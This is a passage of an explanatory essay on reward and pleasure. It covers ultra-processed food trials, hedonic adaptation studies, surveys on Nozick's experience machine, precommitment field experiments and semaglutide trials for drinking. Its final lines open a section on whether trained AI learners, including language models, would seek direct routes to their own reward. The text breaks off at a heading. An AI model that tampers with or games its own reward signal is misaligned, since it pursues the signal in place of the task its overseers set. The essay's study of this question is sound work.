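Participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant, even though the result looks like the effect of a supernormal stimulus. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* concludes that the trial failed to confirm "hyperpalatability", the idea that people overeat such food because it tastes unnaturally good. It suggests that calories per mouthful and eating speed explain the overeating instead. People may eat too much soft, calorie-dense food before they feel full enough to stop. They might also want the food more without liking it more,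 but the trial measured nothing that could separate this explanation from eating speed.

*Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reanalysed meals from the trial and found that people were somewhat sensitive to calories when meals were rich in energy. Eating seems to have an upper limit, unlike the oystercatcher's response to egg size, though food can be made so that people eat past that limit.

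Later trials have found smaller effects. In *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, a 2025 trial, 55 overweight adults in England ate each kind of diet at home for eight weeks, and both diets followed national healthy-eating guidelines. People lost 2.06 per cent of their weight on minimally processed food and 1.05 per cent on ultra-processed food. For someone weighing 90 kilograms, the difference is about 0.9 kilograms after eight weeks, compared with 1.8 kilograms after two weeks in Hall's trial. Participants had been getting at least half their calories from ultra-processed food beforehand, so even a better version of their usual diet helped them lose weight.

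Preston and colleagues gave 43 young men an ultra-processed diet and a minimally processed diet for three weeks each and found no significant difference in energy intake. The men lost weight on the minimally processed diet and stayed about the same on the ultra-processed one. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake*, from June 2026, notes that nobody objectively checked whether the men kept to their diets. Another review from that month, *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*, found only trials of roughly 10 to 55 people, none longer than eight weeks. It's fairly clear that ultra-processed food can make people eat more, at least for a while, but the trials don't show that exaggerated taste is the reason.

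### Lottery winners and accident victims

Many pleasures fade over time, which psychologists call hedonic adaptation. An exaggerated reward would be very hard to give up if it stayed as pleasant as it was on the first day. The most famous evidence for hedonic adaptation is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman. They asked people to rate, from 0 to 5, their happiness and their enjoyment of everyday things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast.

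| Group | People | Happiness now | Everyday pleasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery winners | 22 | 4.00 | 3.33 |
| Comparison group | 22 | 3.82 | 3.82 |
| People paralysed in accidents | 29 | 2.96 | 3.48 |

The accident victims were about a point less happy than the winners, though still above the middle of the scale. People often misreport the study as proof that the two groups ended up equally happy.

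The claim that winning makes no difference is hardly better supported. If people's ratings had a standard deviation of about 1, a comparison of 22 people with 22 others would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points, so Brickman and colleagues could easily have missed a benefit of half a point. They also interviewed each person only once, so they couldn't see anyone adapt.

Panel studies can track adaptation because they question the same people every year. *Reexamining Adaptation and the Set Point Model of Happiness* (2003), by Richard Lucas and colleagues, used a German panel of about 24,000 people. Those who married became slightly more satisfied with life and then, on average, returned to their earlier level. A year later the group reported that people who lost their jobs did not fully recover, even after they found new ones. Disability had a more lasting effect. In a 2007 paper Lucas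 followed 679 Germans and 272 Britons from before they became disabled until years afterwards. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations, enough to take an average person to between about the 34th and the 10th percentile, and recovered little.

Winning a lottery has lasting effects too. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a major draw and compared winners of large prizes with similar players who had won less or nothing. The large-prize winners were more satisfied with their lives, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. Because the draw is random, this is much better evidence than Brickman's.

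The effects on happiness and mental health, however, were significantly smaller. The survey asked separately about happiness and life satisfaction, according to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*. Perhaps rich people keep judging that their lives are going well long after the money has stopped affecting how they feel day to day. So feelings probably adapt more than judgements, but adaptation is neither complete nor automatic.

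### Why a learner might be built to adapt

The prediction error that drives learning fades in the same way. In the earlier juice example, it shrinks towards 0 even though the animal gets the same amount every time. *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2015) proposes that a learner's happiness is this error and not the reward. Under this definition, happiness comes from good luck or from having underestimated the world. A learner that fully understands a world without luck therefore has zero happiness, however good its life is.

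The definition explains why people get used to a pay rise, and why two learners' happiness can't be compared by size alone. It explains less well why some people stay satisfied with a lottery win for ten years. The paper's test of the definition against a gambling experiment, in which people reported their mood every few trials, was inconclusive because the average reward was near zero, so rewards and errors were nearly the same.

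It also doesn't explain what a learner gains by feeling this way. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, looked for a benefit in simulated learners. They rewarded these learners based on the task, what the learner had come to expect, and a comparison with some standard. These learners were less happy than ordinary ones but learned faster.

A simplified example with only the comparison shows how both can be true. Suppose a forager can visit two berry patches, one yielding 4 and the other 9, and always goes to the patch it values most. It starts by valuing both at 0. An ordinary learner that happens to try the poorer patch first gets 4, which is more than 0, so it keeps going back and never discovers the better patch. A second learner also starts at the poorer patch, but it has a standard of 6 and feels only the difference between the yield and that standard. The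 poorer patch feels like 4 − 6 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it expects from the untried patch, so it tries the other. That one feels like 9 − 6 = 3, and it stays. The second learner ends up eating more than the first (9 a day rather than 4) but feeling less reward (3 rather than 4).

In Dubey and colleagues' simulations, comparison helped in the same way, by making learners explore. Expectations were most useful when rewards were rare or the world kept changing. But learners did badly when nothing limited their comparisons. If the forager's standard rises to 10, even the best patch feels like −1, and the forager leaves to look for a better one that doesn't exist.

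These simulations show that adaptation can be useful, but they don't show that it evolved for this reason. A nervous system may also adapt simply because its cells can signal only over a limited range.

### Protection or escalation

Hedonic adaptation should protect people from hijacked reward if the pleasure of a drug or an electrode wears off like any other, but this depends partly on what else loses value at the same time. Suppose a drug is worth 10 to someone and an evening with friends is worth 6. If repetition takes 8 off the drug alone, the drug is worth 2 and the person will prefer the evening with friends. If repetition takes 8 off everything, the drug is worth 2 and the evening is worth −2. The person then still prefers the drug by 4, and life without it has become unpleasant.

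Dezfouli and colleagues' model of cocaine works in the second way. Brickman's 22 lottery winners got less out of everyday pleasures than their neighbours did, which hints at something similar, though the sample is small. However, Lenoir's rats still came to prefer sweet water to cocaine after weeks of heavy use, so ordinary pleasure can't have lost all its appeal.

How people respond to a fading reward also depends on whether they can get more of it. Lottery winners can't win again whenever the first prize begins to feel normal, and people get full when they eat, but a drug user who has developed tolerance can often take a larger dose. A fading reward gives people a reason to look for other rewards, or to escalate if a larger dose is the easiest thing to find.

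The rewarding effect of brain stimulation fades little, at least at some sites. Olds's rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus kept up its pace of self-stimulation for more than a day. Without drugs, the weakest current a rat will work for stays fairly steady, which is what allows researchers to use it to measure the effects of drugs. Stimulation may escape some of the tolerance that drugs produce because the current makes nerve fibres fire directly, even if the receptors a drug would need have changed. Hagen and colleagues' theory suggests another difference, which is that a wire delivers no poison to trigger the body's toxin defences.

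The contrast isn't absolute. The rat with a septal electrode slowed down when it had access to the pedal all day, and Portenoy's patient tampered with her stimulator to get more current, as a drug user might raise a dose. Her case report doesn't establish whether the old setting had stopped working or she had come to want more. The rat experiments leave a similar gap, because any pleasure the rats felt at first could have disappeared within the hour without changing how often they pressed the lever.

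## Surveys on the experience machine and the reluctance to plug in

People, unlike rats, can say whether they would want an artificial source of happiness before they have tried one. Most research on this question uses Robert Nozick's experience machine thought experiment.

### Nozick's argument

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing that they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Every two years they would come out briefly to choose their next experiences. Nozick told readers to ignore who would run the machines, and not to stay out for other people's sake, since everyone else could plug in too. In a 1989 version, people plug in for the rest of their lives and forget having done so. The machines come from "friendly and trustworthy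 beings from another galaxy" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*).

Nozick gave three reasons for refusing to plug in. People want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. The machine would also confine them to a world made by people, cut off from any deeper reality. *An Intentionalist Refutation of the "Experience Machine" Debate* (Agheli, 2020) describes two more devices that Nozick then added. A transformation machine would turn users into whatever they wished to be, and a result machine would produce any effect they wanted on the world. These seem to meet the second objection and part of the first, but Nozick thought most people would still refuse.

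Nozick's target was hedonism, here the view that only pleasant experience makes a life go well for the person living it. If hedonism is right, life in the machine should be better than an ordinary life. As Weijers and Nicholls (2018) present the argument, the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. To refute hedonism, Nozick's supporters must then argue that if reality matters to so many people, it is probably good for its own sake.

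That last step is disputable, because most people could be wrong about what is good for them. But only the earlier steps, which are claims about psychology, are relevant to why people don't seek reward directly. Nozick had no data on them. He was "sharing his own intuition", as the philosopher Frank Hindriks says in the BBC's *Experience machines* (2024).

### Telling people they are already inside

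In 2010, Felipe De Brigard reversed the question by supposing that you are already in the machine. As The Chronicle of Higher Education retells his scenario, a stranger comes to your door and tells you that your whole life so far has been a computer program. You can leave the machine, or stay and forget the conversation.

De Brigard gave different groups of 24 students different descriptions of the real life they would return to if they left the experience machine. When that life was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay in the machine. When it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50 per cent chose to stay. When he said only that life outside was nothing like the life they knew, 59 per cent chose to stay.

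De Brigard attributed this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. People who simply valued reality should choose it about as often from inside the machine as from outside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the fall to 13 per cent in the share choosing reality as support for this interpretation, but that figure comes from the prison version, where almost anyone might prefer the machine. The Monaco figure is more informative, though with 24 students its margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

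Status quo bias can't be the whole explanation, since the quality of life outside made a large difference. Basil Smith also objected in 2011 that leaving the machine would mean losing everyone you know. He surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries, stressed that they would have to start again, and found that 71 per cent would stay. So De Brigard's result probably isn't peculiar to students. But wanting to keep your friends is a good reason to stay, and it would produce the same answers as status quo bias.

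### Choosing for a stranger

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality.

Another 77 students read about a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality permanently. The students had to say which would be best for him, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and about 55 per cent chose the machine.

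Weijers changed the scenario in stages. The table shows the effect of each change, using the differences he gives in a later talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018).

| Scenario | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|
| Nozick's original | 16% |
| Reworded to remove distractions | about 32% |
| Reworded, choosing for a stranger | about 44% |
| Stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine | 55% |

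The last change, meant to neutralise the status quo, accounts for only about 12 of the 40 points. An earlier round with other students gave a similar difference, 60 per cent against 48. The 12 points may overstate status quo bias, because Boris's happy history in the machine also makes it look like a better choice. But the true share could also be larger, because choosing for a stranger may itself weaken the bias.

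*Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* (Stevenson, 2018) reports that hedonists have cited results like these as evidence that there is no widespread intuition against their view. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) replied that Weijers had made the machine much more pleasant than reality. Someone could value both pleasure and reality and still think that Boris should take so large a gain in pleasure. So Rowland told 81 online respondents that Boris would be equally happy either way, and 73 (90 per cent) chose reality.

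Rowland didn't offer the answer that the choice makes no difference, which a convinced hedonist would give. Only one of the 73 wrote that it made none, so the omission probably mattered little. A better objection is that reality required no sacrifice from Boris. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that only pleasure matters should still choose reality if they lose nothing by it. Rowland's survey shows that reality matters to most people, but not how much pleasure they would give up for it. Together with Weijers's 55 per cent, it suggests that many would give up reality for enough pleasure, at least on a stranger's behalf.

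### A pill, and what philosophers say

Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared the machine with an "experience pill". The pill would make people feel much better but leave them living in the world and seeing it as it is. In their survey 29 per cent accepted the machine and 53 per cent accepted the pill. (They also asked about a pill that improves what people can do, without altering how they perceive reality.)

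The 24-point gap between the pill and the machine has two possible causes. People may object less to the pill because it keeps them in touch with reality, or because swallowing a pill is more familiar than floating in a tank. A wish for contact with reality doesn't explain why 47 per cent didn't accept the pill either, though they may have wanted their feelings to fit what was happening to them.

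In a study published in print in 2019, Guido Löhr tested whether philosophers follow the rules of a thought experiment better than other people by giving both groups several versions of the experience machine. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of philosophers and 39 per cent of other people gave reasons that broke the rules or added things that weren't in the scenario.

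In the largest survey, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked academic philosophers in 2020 whether they would enter the machine. Of the 1,642 who answered, 77 per cent said no or leaned towards no, and 13 per cent said yes or leaned towards yes, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. Weijers's students responded to Nozick's original in similar proportions. But the PhilPapers question was only a few words long, so it did not remove the distractions that Weijers had found to matter. Philosophers also know the textbook answer, which for decades was to refuse.

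### Why people refuse

Many people don't accept that the machine would work. Weijers judged that 34 per cent of the students who refused Nozick's machine had rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that it might break down. That is about 22 of the 66. If all 22 had accepted instead, 56 per cent of the students would still have refused. So disbelief inflates the figure but doesn't create the majority. (This takes people's stated reasons at face value, and Weijers accepts that some of them may have made up a reason afterwards.)

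Fear of losing control seems to matter less. In the first round of Weijers's surveys, people in the machine still made their own decisions, while in the second they only felt as if they did. Support for the machine was about five points lower in the second round, a difference small enough to be chance. But respondents were choosing for Boris, and might have cared more about their own freedom. There is less evidence on a related fear, that whoever runs the machine could exploit the people inside, as in the film *The Matrix*.

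People find it harder to set aside their duties to others than Nozick hoped. Students told Weijers that they had responsibilities, and one of Löhr's philosophers wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". To test how much other people matter, Weijers later asked 140 Americans, recruited online, whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine where they would meet improved versions of everyone they loved. Forty-two per cent said yes. When he asked another 101 people to suppose that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would have no further contact with them, 68 per cent said yes.

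Both groups were told to ignore the effects on their families, so duty is probably not the main reason for the rise. More likely, people didn't want to lose the families they had. This complicates the idea that people value reality, since many of them seem to value it in large part for the particular people in it.

Some people find the machine repellent. In Weijers's test of the original scenario, about 10 per cent of the refusals showed what he called overactive imagination, including answers that the machine seemed "scary or unnatural". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it unfair to dismiss these answers, because the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's reasons for staying out. Responses to the experience pill suggest that the tank and electrodes put off more than 10 per cent, but the pill scenario's design can't separate that reaction from a concern for reality.

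Better evidence that people care about reality comes from an experiment that did not ask participants to imagine a machine. Arrieta and Bolte (2023), in *Red or Blue Pill*, had participants make decisions for another participant, "Alex", who preferred one object to another. Alex's belief about whether he would get the object he wanted could differ from what he actually got. Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports that 42 per cent of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22 per cent as wholly dependent on them, and 29 per cent as a matter of both. So most participants thought that a false belief can leave someone worse off even if he never finds out. However, the decisions concerned only an object, which matters much less than a whole life.

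A concern for reality therefore still explains some refusals after other causes are taken into account, though it is weaker than responses to Nozick's original scenario suggest. In Weijers's online survey, which used a carefully worded scenario, 58 per cent refused to plug in, down from the 84 per cent who refused Nozick's version. Status quo bias, attachment to existing relationships and doubts about the machine probably explain much of the difference, although the two groups of respondents also differed.

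In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the list of explanations. He also points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But those users know that the world is virtual, meet real people there and can log out, so they give up much less than Nozick's machine would require. There doesn't seem to be a recent survey about virtual-reality headsets or brain implants that people could buy. In Weijers's first online survey, people who were more interested in virtual reality were more likely to plug in, as were people who had felt depressed during the past week. But he tested many possible predictors without correcting for their number, and neither of these was significant in his second survey.

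### A false life is not a wire

Nozick's machine also uses electrodes, but to simulate a whole life, including friends, work and occasional grief. A wirehead gets only the reward signal and needn't believe anything false. For example, Portenoy's patient knew that her sensations came from a stimulator she controlled with a dial.

Refusal rates for the experience machine can't simply be applied to brain stimulation. Someone who rejects the machine because it deceives people can't reject an electrode for the same reason. Someone who would plug in for the experience of writing novels and climbing mountains might see no point in a current that provides neither. The experience pill is closer to a drug such as cocaine or amphetamine, which changes how people feel far more than what they see.

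The survey closest to wireheading is Inglis's 2021 study at a Chinese university. Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that gives a constant heroin-like high, with no virtual world. Only 5.3 per cent of participants said this was a good future that we should want to achieve. The figure isn't directly comparable with those from the other surveys, because participants were judging a future for everyone rather than choosing for themselves. They may also have pictured the constant high as boring or disgusting, although Inglis stipulated pure pleasure.

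About half of Hindriks and Douven's respondents would take a pill that gave them artificial pleasure but left the rest of their lives in place, while almost none of Inglis's approved of pleasure that replaced everything else. This suggests that people may object less to an unearned reward than to having nothing else. Testing this would require asking the same people about both kinds of pleasure in the same words.

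### Answers given before the first dose

Smith argued that nobody can test the experience machine by survey, because a person reading about it isn't in the same position as someone facing the choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this distance is an advantage, since people judge more calmly when nothing is at stake. That defence is reasonable if the aim is to find out what people value on reflection, but it doesn't help predict what they would do.

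People's stated choices can make them look better than their real ones do. In the experiments reported in *What we say and what we do*, participants could keep money by letting someone else receive electric shocks, and they kept more of it when the money and the shocks were real. Many people would regard plugging in as self-indulgent, so they may be more willing to refuse a hypothetical machine than a real one. But fear of an irreversible operation could instead make them more likely to refuse a real one, and nobody has a working machine to test this.

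People may also be guessing about a reward they have never had. *Preference discovery* (2025) describes an online experiment in which participants had to learn by trial which fictitious goods were worth most to them. They eventually learned most, but not all, of their preferences, and they reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds. A person who refuses an unfamiliar pleasure could be wrong about it in the same way, and would not discover the mistake without trying it.

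Weijers tried to make up for respondents' lack of experience with the machine by telling them that they had already used it and found it vastly more enjoyable than ordinary life. This told them about the pleasure but didn't give them a memory of it or a craving for it. The man in Tübingen, by contrast, had already felt the effect of 4 volts when he asked to leave the hospital on a higher setting.

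In the experiment on fictitious goods, participants tried things and learned about tastes that the experimenters had fixed in advance. A drug or an electrode can change a person's tastes, so even an accurate answer given beforehand may stop being true. Portenoy's patient had agreed to an electrode for pain, and knowing her opinion of Nozick's machine would have done very little to help her doctors predict how she would later use the dial.

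## Field experiments on avoiding temptation in advance

People who expect a reward to change what they want can act before it does. For example, a drinker can pour out his gin, and a gambler can ask a casino to refuse him entry. This precommitment makes sense only if they expect to choose differently later and think that choice will be worse.

### Refusing next week, accepting today

Economists usually represent impatience with a discount factor, δ, which shrinks a benefit by the same proportion for each day of delay. Someone who discounts this way never changes their mind just because time has passed. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which the economist David Laibson made popular in 1997, adds a factor β that shrinks everything not happening today:

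$$U_t = u_t + \beta\,(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots)$$

Here $u_t$ is how good day $t$ is. Suppose a drug adds 10 to the day a person takes it and subtracts 14 from the next day. Let β be 0.6 and δ be 1, since ordinary impatience hardly matters over a week. When the person considers a dose for next week, both effects lie in the future, so the dose is worth 0.6 × (10 − 14) = −2.4 and the person refuses it. When the day arrives, the pleasure counts in full, so the dose is worth 10 − 0.6 × 14 = 1.6 and the person takes it.

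Someone who foresees this reversal has a reason to arrange a fine for taking the drug, while someone who doesn't sees no need for one. A fine of 2, due on the day, lowers the dose's value to −0.4. A person who partly foresees the reversal may end up worst off. If they think their β will be 0.7, they expect the dose to be worth 10 − 0.7 × 14 = 0.2, so they settle for a fine of 1. On the day, the dose is still worth 0.6 after the fine, so they take the drug and pay the fine.

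### When choice stops following preference

In that example, the person always does what they most want at the time. Bernheim and Rangel (2004), in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, propose instead that much drug use by addicted people is a mistake. In their model, experience with a drug makes people sensitive to cues that trigger this mistake, and people know this and try to manage it. When a cue triggers the "hot" state, the person uses the drug whatever the consequences, so a fine doesn't deter them, but they can still prevent the mistake by avoiding the cue beforehand.

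Suppose a party would bring someone 3 units of benefit and using the drug there would do them 10 units of harm. If the party has a one-in-five chance of triggering use, the expected harm is 2 units, so they go. If further drug use raises the chance to one in two, the expected harm is 5 units, so they stay at home. The model explains well why people trying to quit avoid certain streets and friends. But Hart's cocaine smokers often took $5 instead of a dose, so if the hot state exists, people with a drug in front of them aren't always in it.

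The economist Thomas Schelling treated self-command as a contest between a person and their later self. In 1984 he described a clinic in Denver where cocaine users could leave a letter incriminating themselves, which the clinic would mail if a random test found cocaine. A doctor, for example, might address a confession to the state medical board.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks a reward's value rises so steeply as it gets close that one ordinary process can produce both a resolution and the lapse from it. According to *Picoeconomics of Addiction* (2018), many modern theories instead assume a steady, rational self that a primitive process now and then attacks. Ainslie doubts that people have such a self. In 1974 he gave pigeons a choice between a little food at once and more food later, and nearly all of them chose the immediate food. He then added a key that, if pecked early enough,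 stopped the immediate option from appearing. Three of the ten pigeons pecked it consistently, and they stopped when it no longer had that effect. Precommitment apparently doesn't require much reflection, though the pigeons may have just learned which key led to more food.

### Three field experiments

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) tested a contract with financial penalties. Staff from a bank in the Philippines approached smokers in the street and offered a randomly chosen group an account that paid no interest. Smokers who signed up deposited money for six months, usually with a collector who visited each week, and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got their money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity. The average balance reached about $11, roughly what a client would have spent on cigarettes over that time.

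For *Alcohol and Self-Control*, Schilbach (2019) paid 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India, to visit an office every evening for three weeks and take a breath test. Some could choose between a flat sum and a payment that depended on the test, which was 120 rupees if they arrived sober and 60 if they had any alcohol in their blood. A driver who preferred the test-based payment to a flat 150 rupees gave up 30 rupees a visit, about a tenth of a day's income, even if he always arrived sober.

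Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults for *Digital Addiction* (2021) and gave a random group an app that let them limit their time on each app on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day.

| Experiment | Chose to restrict themselves | Effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking contract | 11% of those offered it | 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more passed a nicotine test | Still present at 12 months, six months after the contract ended |
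| Pay for sobriety | About half at a possible cost, a third at a certain cost | 13 percentage points more sober visits, but little change in total drinking | No sign of a lasting fall in drinking |
| Phone limits | 78% set limits that bound them | 22 minutes less a day (16%) on six tempting apps | Declined slightly over 12 weeks, with limits still available |

Of the 83 smokers who signed the contract, 54 failed the six-month test. The effect in the table comes from comparing everyone who received the offer with smokers who didn't, so it isn't just due to keener quitters signing up. But those who signed can't account for the whole estimate. Across the 781 smokers offered the contract, an effect of 3.5 percentage points would mean about 27 extra non-smokers at 12 months, yet only 21 of those who signed passed that test. Either the offer also helped some people who turned it down, or luck inflated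 the estimate. The weekly visits from a collector may have mattered as much as the money. One woman, who worked in a bar where customers kept offering her cigarettes, told interviewers that she had resisted for fear of losing her savings, but she began smoking again after getting them back.

The Chennai drivers mostly moved their drinking to later in the evening, which met the terms of their agreement and still benefited them. Men who received the sobriety incentives saved over 50 per cent more at the office than men on flat pay, even though their earnings hardly changed.

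In the phone experiment, Allcott and his colleagues also offered some people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. These people cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and by 19 minutes a day in the three weeks afterwards. The limits had a smaller effect, but people chose them without being paid. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of use of these apps. That figure depends on their model, and the participants had volunteered through online advertisements. The surveys also guided people through setting limits, so the app alone would probably have reduced use by less.

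### Asking to be shut out

Self-exclusion is much stricter than a phone limit. A gambler signs an agreement that requires casinos or betting sites to turn them away, often for years and in some places for life. In Great Britain, one free registration with the service GAMSTOP blocks a person from all licensed gambling sites for six months to five years.

Sarah Nelson and colleagues (2010) interviewed 113 people who had joined Missouri's casino exclusion programme four to ten years earlier. Most now gambled less and had fewer problems from it. But half of those who tried to get back into a Missouri casino succeeded, so the researchers credited the act of enrolling more than the enforcement. They may be right, but people tend to enrol when their gambling is at its worst, and many would have improved anyway. The researchers also couldn't interview most of the people they looked for, and those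 who had relapsed may have been harder to find. Without a randomly chosen comparison group, studies like this one can't show how much the ban itself helped.

### Whether people really want to be bound

People tend to be much less willing to commit themselves in advance when doing so costs money. In one experiment that Schilbach reviews, 59 per cent of students accepted a free restriction on their own later choices, but only 9 per cent accepted it when it cost 25 cents. In another, 14 per cent of smokers at an American company chose to put money at risk, close to the 11 per cent in the Philippines. The phone limits were far more popular, but they were free and users could loosen them by the next day.

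People who accept a commitment may not understand it or want it. Mariana Carrera and colleagues offered American gym members some contracts that rewarded only going often and others that rewarded only staying away. Some people accepted both kinds, which suggests confusion or a habit of saying yes to researchers. A driver in Chennai might likewise have chosen the sobriety payments because he thought Schilbach approved of them.

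Schilbach can't rule this out, but he has good reasons to doubt that it explains the result. His staff checked that the men understood the choices, and each choice could cost them real money. The men chose three times over two weeks, and their interest in the sobriety payments rose slightly. In the phone experiment, people kept their limits for weeks, which is harder to explain as politeness than a single signature. These two studies are strong evidence against Becker and Murphy's rational user, who would never pay to remove an option.

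More than 70 per cent of the Filipino smokers offered the contract said they wanted to stop at some point in their lives, so the 89 per cent who did not sign were not necessarily content to smoke. Some may have expected to quit without it, and others may have had no money to spare or not trusted the bank. Many of those who signed failed to quit, as one would expect of people who only partly foresee their own weakness and choose too small a penalty. However, some may have known the odds and thought an attempt was worth the risk.

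### Medicines that weaken a reward

Disulfiram deters drinking by blocking an enzyme that the body needs to break down alcohol, so a drink brings on flushing, nausea and a pounding heart. A person who takes the pill in the morning can't safely drink that evening, but they must keep choosing to take it. In a 1986 trial with 605 male US veterans, Richard Fuller and colleagues found that men given disulfiram were no more likely to stay abstinent than the others, and only about a fifth of the men took their pills reliably.

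Naltrexone reduces the reward instead of adding a punishment. It blocks opioid receptors, so heroin has little effect and alcohol often becomes less rewarding. With a monthly injection, patients decide whether to take the drug once a month instead of every day. *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which patients given the injection had about 1.2 fewer heavy drinking days a month than those given placebo.

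Semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, imitates GLP-1, a gut hormone that reduces appetite. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder* (2025), Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues gave low doses or a placebo to 48 people who weren't seeking treatment. Those on semaglutide drank less in a laboratory test and had weaker cravings. They also had fewer drinks per drinking day, but not fewer drinking days. These changes came without deliberate effort to cut down, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Semaglutide Reduces Cravings in Adults with Alcohol Use Disorder*. The drug seems to have changed what people wanted rather than helped them keep a resolution.

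Klausen and colleagues treated 108 people in Copenhagen who had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. A nurse gave each of them a weekly injection of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks, and all could have talking therapy. The share of days with heavy drinking fell by 41.1 percentage points with semaglutide and 26.4 with placebo. After adjustment, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. This looks much better than naltrexone's 1.2 days, but the trials enrolled different people and nobody compared the two drugs directly.

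Nausea affected 57 per cent of the semaglutide group and 7 per cent of the placebo group, so many patients could probably guess which they were getting. A blood marker of drinking fell only in the semaglutide group, which is good evidence that the benefit wasn't just in what patients reported. (The marker didn't change at all with placebo, so those patients may have exaggerated how much they had cut down.)

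Other results are less consistent. A 2026 trial of semaglutide pills also found fewer heavy drinking days (Kelley, 2026, *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?*). But the pills didn't significantly reduce the number of drinks per day or the trial's main measure, craving in a laboratory test (Singh and Das, 2026, *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking*). An earlier trial of exenatide, a related drug, found no overall benefit. No trial has shown that people keep drinking less after they stop taking such a drug. A larger trial, planned for 622 veterans at 18 US centres, was due to start recruiting in August 2026 (ABC11, 2026, *Could GLP-1 drugs help treat alcohol addiction?*).

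Many people experience this effect without seeking it. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of those who drank when they started a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months. Taking semaglutide is a precommitment against alcohol only if the person takes it to want alcohol less, and not just to lose weight. It is an unusual form of precommitment because it reduces the desire for alcohol but leaves the alcohol within reach.

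### People who never start

The simplest way to avoid being changed by a drug is never to take it. Most people never try heroin or cocaine, but they may have many reasons besides foreseeing that they could become addicted.

Access and price matter. Heroin use was more than twenty times as common among American soldiers in Vietnam as among the Americans in Anthony and colleagues' survey. The comparison is rough because the soldiers were young men at war, but a gap this large suggests that many people who never try heroin would try it in other surroundings. Still, most of the soldiers didn't use it.

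The law alone seems to matter less, judging by what people say. In a 2007 Zogby poll of about 1,000 likely US voters, 99 per cent said they would be unlikely to use hard drugs such as heroin or cocaine if they became legal. The group that commissioned the poll opposed prohibition, and likely voters probably use fewer drugs than other people. Legalisation would also leave stigma and danger in place, and we can't tell from the answers which of the two puts people off.

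People can come to see a drug as more dangerous even when it is no harder to get. The basketball player Len Bias died after taking cocaine in 1986. In the annual survey Monitoring the Future, the share of American final-year school students who saw great risk in trying cocaine once or twice rose from about 34 per cent that year to 48 per cent the next. The share who had used it in the past year fell from about 13 to 10 per cent, although slightly more students said it was easy to get. Fear probably explains the fall, but Bias's death was a warning that cocaine can kill, not that it can make people want the wrong things.

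The surveys here don't separate foresight about addiction from other reasons for refusing a drug. A survey could do this by asking people whether they would try heroin once if it were legal, free, safe and private, then asking the same people to suppose that it also couldn't make them want more. Those who changed their answer from no to yes would have refused at first because of what the drug might do to their desires.

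The clearest evidence that people protect their present aims from a later desire comes from people who have already felt that desire. The Chennai drivers had been drinking for more than a decade on average, and Portenoy's patient had long used her stimulator when she begged her family to limit her access. Their efforts show that people can still care enough about their other aims to resist a strong reward, though they often fail. People who have never tried a drug seldom need a contract to keep away from it, so their aims are much easier to protect, but it is also much harder to tell whether they are protecting them on purpose.

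## Reward-seeking in trained AI: arguments from the human case and experiments

A person who has never taken heroin can refuse it because they can foresee what it would do to them. Researchers have argued since at least 2011 about whether an artificial learner would refuse a direct route to its own reward, often reasoning from the human case. More recently, they have begun to test this on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

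### The delusion box

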